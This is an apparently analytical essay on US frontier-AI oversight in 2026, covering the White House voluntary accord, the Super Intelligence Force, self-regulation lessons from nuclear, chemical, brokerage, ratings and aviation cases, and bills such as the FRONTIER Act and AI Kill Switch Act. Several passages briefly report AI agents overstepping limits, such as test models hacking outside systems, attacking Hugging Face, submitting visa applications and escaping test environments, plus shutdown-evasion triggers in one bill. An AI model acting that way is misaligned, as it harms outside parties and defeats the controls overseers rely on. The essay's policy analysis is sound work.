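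Most frontier developers already have something like the internal controls in the accord, and those controls failed repeatedly before the signing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which models reached systems they were not supposed to.

An internal team helps only if executives listen to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Board committees may have a similar problem. At Meta, the committee's members will owe their seats to Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes.

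The external auditor is the most promising addition, but a company can choose an undemanding one. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A lab could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to topics where it expects to do well. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her criticism is correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common auditor or agreed testing method.

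Each of the four layers operates within a single company. The signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but no company commits to inspecting another or penalising one that falls short. The Accord is therefore closer to six separate promises than to an industry policing itself, although VandeHei and Allen think the companies may eventually regulate one another.

### Who signed, and the case for signing

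The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord does not cover Microsoft or Amazon, which train large models of their own, or any Chinese developer.

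The accord's text came from the industry. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relies on Semafor's reporting, traces it to a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped bring in other companies.

The main strength of this process is its speed. Six competitors agreed on a text in about a week, and it applied to models they were already training, while Congress has failed for years to pass a general AI law. A modest pledge may therefore be more realistic than a strict law. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg also described it as a beginning.

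Critics worry that voluntary commitments could become a substitute for law. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Graham Steele argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House seemed to be retreating from its June order on government review of models before release. The signatories acknowledged that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but set no date or condition for doing so.

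### The December deadlines

The Accord originally contained no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 government officials and the six companies met and agreed on several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

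These dates make the Accord easier to check, because outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start before the companies have to settle the standards, so they may at first have little to measure the controls against. Each company also sets its own standards, so a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily.

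The wording on boards is even weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force must both keep the United States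 ahead in AI and recommend how to oversee it, combining two roles that Congress separated for nuclear power in 1974.

The Force's first action went beyond the voluntary Accord. Anthropic had told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. None went further, and the department's systems were not compromised. The Force responded by stating that reporting and remedying such incidents was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

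The Force described reporting as a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, notes that nothing was said about how officials would monitor compliance or punish companies that did not report. On 15 October the Force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter. It commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government about breaches and other problems, while Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord.

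Two days later Clayton said Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But police officers enforce laws, and Congress has not passed one that requires frontier developers to report such incidents. Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and its recommendations are due in February 2027.

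The companies will probably obey anyway. They saw in June how quickly the Commerce Department could get Anthropic's models taken offline, and none will want to test what else officials might do. A threat like that can work, but it leaves companies unsure which incidents matter and what will happen after they report one.

### The nuclear operators

The best-known success of industry self-policing is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded INPO before the end of the year. Every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident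 anywhere could close them all.

Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, including engineers on loan from other companies, spends two weeks inspecting each plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn how their plants compare at a closed annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the operators jointly own considers the grades when setting them. By 2010 INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of nearly $100 million, around ten times what Congress now gives its AI testing centre each year.

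In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO was only one reason for the drop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules over the same period, and companies earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Self-policing also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

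INPO also needed the regulator's power. For years it warned Philadelphia Electric about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, but the company changed little until the NRC shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company, whose chairman and president soon left.

The crucial difference between labs and these utilities is that labs compete with each other. Most utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from Georgia could help a plant in Pennsylvania without her employer losing customers. An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI would see the research plans of her employer's closest competitor.

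### The chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The chemical industry feared harsh new laws. In 1988 its main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada, and required its members to take part. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. But they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

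Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They compared the toxic emissions that members' and non-members' American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and the chemicals it made. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme may have helped companies look responsible without having to change much.

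The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published a later comparison in 2013, using data from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that the programme reduced accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants.

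Members had a much stronger shared interest in preventing accidents than in cutting emissions, because an explosion appears on television and damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas few people notice slightly higher emissions. This could explain why the results differ, though the studies cannot prove it. If the explanation is right, the Accord is more likely to prevent another embarrassing break-in by an AI agent than a danger the public doesn't see, such as badly protected model weights.

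### The stockbrokers and their government supervisor

American stockbrokers police themselves under much closer supervision. A 1938 law let them form an association supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator. The association's successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private body that its members pay for, and it oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

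Almost every firm that sells shares to the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. FINRA examines and fines firms, and in a typical year it expels a handful of them and bars well over a hundred people. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

That supervision proved necessary in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading shares on Nasdaq almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, from which they earned their profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police its members, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. Outsiders with access to price data discovered the problem, and a government agency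 had the power to make the self-regulator fix it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted to use this model for AI. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body that the labs would fund and the government would back, with independent experts holding a majority on its board. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, labs would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

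That month, the administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the regulator's success would depend on how officials designed it. The Accord, signed two months later, kept the industry's role but did not provide for a common body or compulsory testing.

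### How the Accord compares

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Stockbrokers | Accord signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can members see each other's conduct? | Yes, through joint inspections and grades | Hardly, since companies assessed themselves | Mostly through FINRA, which examines every firm | No, since each company hires its own auditor |
| Can they punish a member? | Yes, through embarrassment and insurance costs | In theory, by expulsion | Yes, through fines and expulsion from the business | The Accord provides no penalty |
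| Do they fear something worse? | Yes, closure by the NRC or the public | Yes, but less as Bhopal faded | Yes, direct action by the SEC | Somewhat, but the threat is vague |
| Do members compete? | Very little | Yes | Yes | Intensely |

The Accord most resembles early Responsible Care, although its external auditors are an improvement on companies assessing themselves. The signatories accept no limit on speed, so even good audits would leave the race in place, as Gan's model illustrates.

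Labs have one way to learn about each other, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety together. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new abilities. In July 2026 xAI was still the only major American lab outside it. The Forum could become a place for labs to discuss the Accord's standards, but it does not grade or discipline its members, and its membership doesn't match the Accord's list of signatories.

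The FTC might penalize a company for breaking the Accord, since it has long treated broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps lead the Force, is well placed to try this. It would work best against a company that hired no auditor, because one that hired a weak auditor could reasonably argue that it had kept its word.

It is harder to judge how much AI companies fear government regulation if the Accord fails. Nuclear operators accepted self-policing partly because they knew the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. The EU already has binding AI rules, and most Americans want independent safety standards. But Trump opposes new regulation, and a company that expects no federal law loses little if the Accord fails.

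### What rivals may legally agree

Self-policing requires competitors to cooperate, which antitrust law restricts for good reason. The Nasdaq dealers used their close relations to keep prices high. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Labs that set safety standards together could likewise agree on standards convenient for all of them.

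An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. American engineers banned competitive bidding in their profession, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a profession could not overrule that decision. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

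| What the labs might do together | Likely antitrust risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about hacking methods and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Set common tests and minimum safeguards | Moderate, and higher if the rules keep smaller rivals out |
| Refuse to deal with a lab that fails an audit | High without government backing |
| Agree to delay models or limit training | High, because they would be restricting what they sell |

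The legally safest kinds of cooperation are therefore the ones that slow the race least. The government told companies in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and Clayton's reporting system could build on that guidance. Joint penalties and limits on the speed of development would be much safer if a statute supported them, as one does when stockbrokers expel a competitor. Until Congress or the antitrust agencies grant some protection, such as the waivers Amodei has asked for, a lab's lawyers have good reason to advise against the agreements that would restrain the lab most.

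## Licensed auditors and independent oversight boards

Labs need a law to discipline one another safely, but a law could also give that job to outsiders. Under the White House Accord, each lab voluntarily chooses its own auditor. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Purser worries that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. If audits are compulsory, somebody has to decide who may act as an auditor and what happens when an auditor finds a serious danger.

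### Regulatory markets

In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in a paper called "Regulatory Markets" that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would decide what outcome the public will accept, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and every AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete for customers and choose their own methods, but the government could take away their licences if they did not achieve the outcome.

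Suppose the government allows self-driving cars one serious crash per ten million miles. One private regulator might inspect the software, while another might demand live data from every car. Officials can judge both methods by the crash rate, so they don't need to know in advance which is better.

This would help make up for governments' greatest weakness, their lack of knowledge. A private regulator can pay more than the civil service and change its tests without waiting for a new law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects a market of private regulators to attract former lab engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government AI institutes.

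Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark relied on government supervision to prevent this, which should work for car crashes because they are common enough to count, but catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a careless regulator lets a lab run a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, while a careful one keeps the risk at another lab to 0.1%. The first lab would still have a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years, compared with 99% for the second. Officials would learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which regulator to trust. They could learn more from near misses, such as models escaping from test environments, but they would also have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes expertise they weren't supposed to need under the scheme.

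### A developer's path through the FRONTIER Act

The most developed American version of this idea is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the main safety provisions of the earlier Great American AI Act and calls its private regulators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

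Suppose a lab has earned $20 billion over the past three years and spent $30 billion developing AI. Its newest model is a frontier model under the bill because training it, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The lab's duties depend on its size.

| Developer's size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
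| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire an IVO to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The lab counts as very large, so it has all of these duties. But a developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds. King, who supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and still avoid the strictest duties. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

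The lab would have to publish its framework within a year of the bill becoming law. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the framework. If the lab made a major change to it, the lab would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

The lab then chooses an IVO from those the Under Secretary has licensed. To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get problems corrected. The lab's duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary is slow or no applicant is good enough, this duty, the most important part of the law, will not take effect.

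The IVO can ask for unredacted records, talk to staff and examine the lab's systems. It also examines models that the lab uses only internally, which most existing rules in Europe and China do not cover. It has to decide whether the lab's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, less than the expected benefits, so the model passes. The bill does not say who has to receive the benefits, so the lab's customers could gain while other people bore the risk. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the expected loss well, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

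The IVO must report at least every six months. After each report, the bill sets a timetable:

| Time after the report | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The Under Secretary and the lab receive the report at the same time |
| Within 14 days | The lab tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections |
| Up to 7 days later | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
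| Within 30 days | The lab sends the Under Secretary this opinion and publishes the report, with redactions |

Sending the report to the lab and officials at the same time is a good safeguard, because the lab cannot see a draft first and persuade the IVO to soften its findings. The lab and the IVO can still discuss the findings beforehand, however. If the IVO later realises that a favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to say so. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's results.

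If the lab refuses access or misses a deadline, it risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not expressly require the lab to make the corrections. The Under Secretary could add that duty by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on when correction becomes mandatory. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

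An IVO loses its licence if it stops being independent, if its methods become obsolete or if models it has approved turn out to have inadequate protection. In the last case, it can keep the licence by showing that it reported the problem and the lab ignored its advice, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing.

Victims of a catastrophe would have little chance of successfully suing the IVO. They could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because a small firm could never insure itself against damages that large. But the protection also means that a careless IVO would risk little except its licence.

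### Emergency orders

If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use with or without a referral from an IVO.

In the most urgent cases, the Secretary can issue a provisional order without warning, based on a preliminary judgement. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making new findings. Disobeying an order could cost the lab $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys one could go to prison for up to ten years.

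This is much closer to a settled procedure than anything the US government used in 2026. Its main weakness is that, except on constitutional grounds, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The lab could lose 45 days of business to a mistaken order, and if the Secretary then let the order lapse, a judge might never decide whether it was justified.

The bill would also stop other officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model by citing imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still cite a different reason. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it got two of Anthropic's models taken offline in June 2026, and a future government could argue that it was concerned about foreign access, not an imminent catastrophe.

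### The exclusion for lawful federal activity

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed hundreds of people, the deaths would not count, and an IVO would have no duty to assess the danger beforehand. The definition would not cover mass surveillance even without this exclusion, because it is limited to deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

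One reason for this exclusion is that generals already answer to Congress and the laws of war, and another is that few people would want a private firm to approve military operations. But the exclusion means the FRONTIER Act checks companies and not the state, so the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, would get no new oversight. An unlawful operation would not qualify for the exclusion, but the power to act on it would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss.

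The Secretary may have other conflicts. In November 2026 House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the current secretary, had influenced his decisions on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even if the investigation finds nothing wrong, the department that promotes American exports would be deciding when to shut down one of the country's most valuable products. But the bill provides some outside checks. Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, and its audit office would report each year on whether IVOs were independent.

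### Anthropic's draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two other proposals would give different people the power to stop a model. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which Reuters summarised. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

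| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor? | The Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs | Nobody licenses evaluators, but they register with the Commerce Department | The reported terms include no auditor |
| Who pays? | The lab hires the IVO; officials would write the rules on funding and conflicts of interest | The lab may pay, but not according to the result | Not applicable |
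| Who can halt a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| On what evidence? | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary judgement for up to 45 days | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Signs such as a model hiding its abilities or evading shutdown, loss of control, or harm of at least 10 deaths or $100 million |
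| Which state laws does it override? | Those imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Some laws on the same three subjects | None reported; Lieu opposes any federal limit on stricter state laws |

Anthropic's draft gives a lab the most protection from an arbitrary order. The Commerce Department would need a judge's approval to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after its experience in June, but the rule is also good in principle. It need not be very slow, since American judges can grant temporary orders within hours. The greater difficulty is that the department would have to show an imminent danger, and a lab's weights may already have leaked by then.

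The draft is weaker on auditors. Clark helped invent a system in which a bad private regulator could lose its licence, but his company's draft would only require evaluators to register. The draft may cover more developers, though. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier policy framework, on which the draft builds, would apply to developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Because a developer would need to pass only one of these thresholds, the rule would close the gap King found in the FRONTIER Act.

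Lieu's bill sets the lowest bar for action. It would require companies to build in the ability to slow down or shut off their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A legal power to halt a model requires that ability anyway. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

Even so, the bill might not have applied to the attack that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to customers and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack involved a model OpenAI had not released and began during a test. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power over development and internal use is better suited to that kind of incident.

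The FRONTIER Act's wording on state laws is also ambiguous. King describes the act as overriding new state rules, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at frontier safety laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. "New" in the bill could mean new laws or any duty that a state law adds. Illinois could lose the most because it was the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports.

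### Where the bills stand

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on any of these proposals. In August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on keeping models contained during testing (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a bill combining the act with other AI measures (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

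Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom asked for, and require audits of AI that helps build its own successors. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

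Lieu's bill is still in committee. He wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. Anthropic's draft is still private, and The Next Web reported in October that the company planned to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

The new Democratic majorities will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. A stronger FRONTIER Act would therefore need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes. If Trahan loses Obernolte's support, she could fail to get either.

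### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All the proposals that use private auditors let the lab choose and pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually good evidence of how this can go wrong. Industrial plants there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution board, which could shut a plant down or cut off its water and electricity.

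Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system in an experiment with 473 plants, and published the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned auditors instead of letting the plants pick their own. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

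Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit, which suggests they were making the numbers up.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and the dirtiest ones improved most. They had good reason to clean up once the board could learn how much they really polluted and punish them.

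The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. When a second engineer's reading differed from the auditor's, the researchers knew the auditor had probably been wrong, but two AI evaluators might disagree because neither has a reliable test.

Even so, the experiment supports assigning auditors independently, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their work. The FRONTIER Act allows for repeated assessments but leaves the choice of IVO to the lab. Anthropic's ban on paying for a favourable result would not solve the problem either, because an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The evaluator METR does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted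 free access to models and computing credits.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012). Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one charging issuers. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged them.

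The consequences were much worse when the agencies rated complicated bundles of mortgages. An issuer could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one it liked best. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest was one cause. Another was that the agencies seriously underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

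Shopping for an opinion can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three IVOs examine the same model and estimate its yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.5%, 1% and 2%. If the lab can choose among them, the public will hear only the 0.5% estimate. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model of the ratings market that this bias grows as products become more complex, because honest opinions then differ more. Frontier models are among the most complex products, so their risk estimates may be especially prone to this bias.

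The history of ratings therefore supports stopping labs from collecting several opinions and using the most favorable one. The simplest way is to have somebody else choose the IVO. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have an independent board assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law required only a study, and regulators never introduced the system. A weaker safeguard would require labs to disclose every preliminary assessment and explain publicly why they had changed their IVO. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no such rule, though the Under Secretary could probably write one.

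### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. At Boeing about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor had caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. FAA officials had approved the plane without fully understanding this software, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled them about it.

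A House committee investigation in 2020 also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees who certified aircraft for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. That December, Congress required the FAA to approve each person who does this job and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with their work.

IVOs would avoid part of this problem because their staff would not work for the lab. But the Boeing case also shows why a regulator needs enough experts of its own to notice what the people it relies on have missed. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. The FRONTIER Act omits that funding and sets no overall budget for the Under Secretary. Without money for staff, the Under Secretary could appear to license IVOs competently and still be unable to tell a good assessment from a bad one.

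Delegation can work, since flying became far safer over decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. But the agency had long experience with aircraft and detailed crash records to learn from, and AI evaluators have much less of both.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, doubts that outside organisations can replace government reviews. He thinks they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 with Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

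He is probably right about some dangers, because a private evaluator without access to government intelligence may not know which biological or hacking methods matter most. But the NSA works in secret and sometimes benefits from security weaknesses that nobody else has found. Review by both private evaluators and the government would make it harder for either a lab or an agency to hide a dangerous result.

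### Meta's Oversight Board

IVOs would depend on labs for their business and on officials for their licences. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to create an overseer that answers to neither a company nor a government. Facebook, as Meta was then called, set it up in 2020 to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. In the Just Security essay, one of the board's founding members defends it as an imperfect but working model for AI.

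A user who disagrees with Meta's decision on a post can appeal to the Oversight Board, which picks a small number of cases to review. Its decision on the post is binding. In one recent case, the Board overruled Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta can reject them.

In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ruled that the company should have removed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took the video down, as the ruling required, but refused the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

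The founding member openly acknowledges that the Board depends on Meta. The company chose many of the first members, although the Board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board. According to the essay, this has not compromised the Board's independence, though that is hard for outsiders to check. The trust is still better than an annual fee, because Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and a further $150 million in 2022, so it could not cut off the money over a single unwelcome ruling. It could still decline to contribute again when the money runs low.

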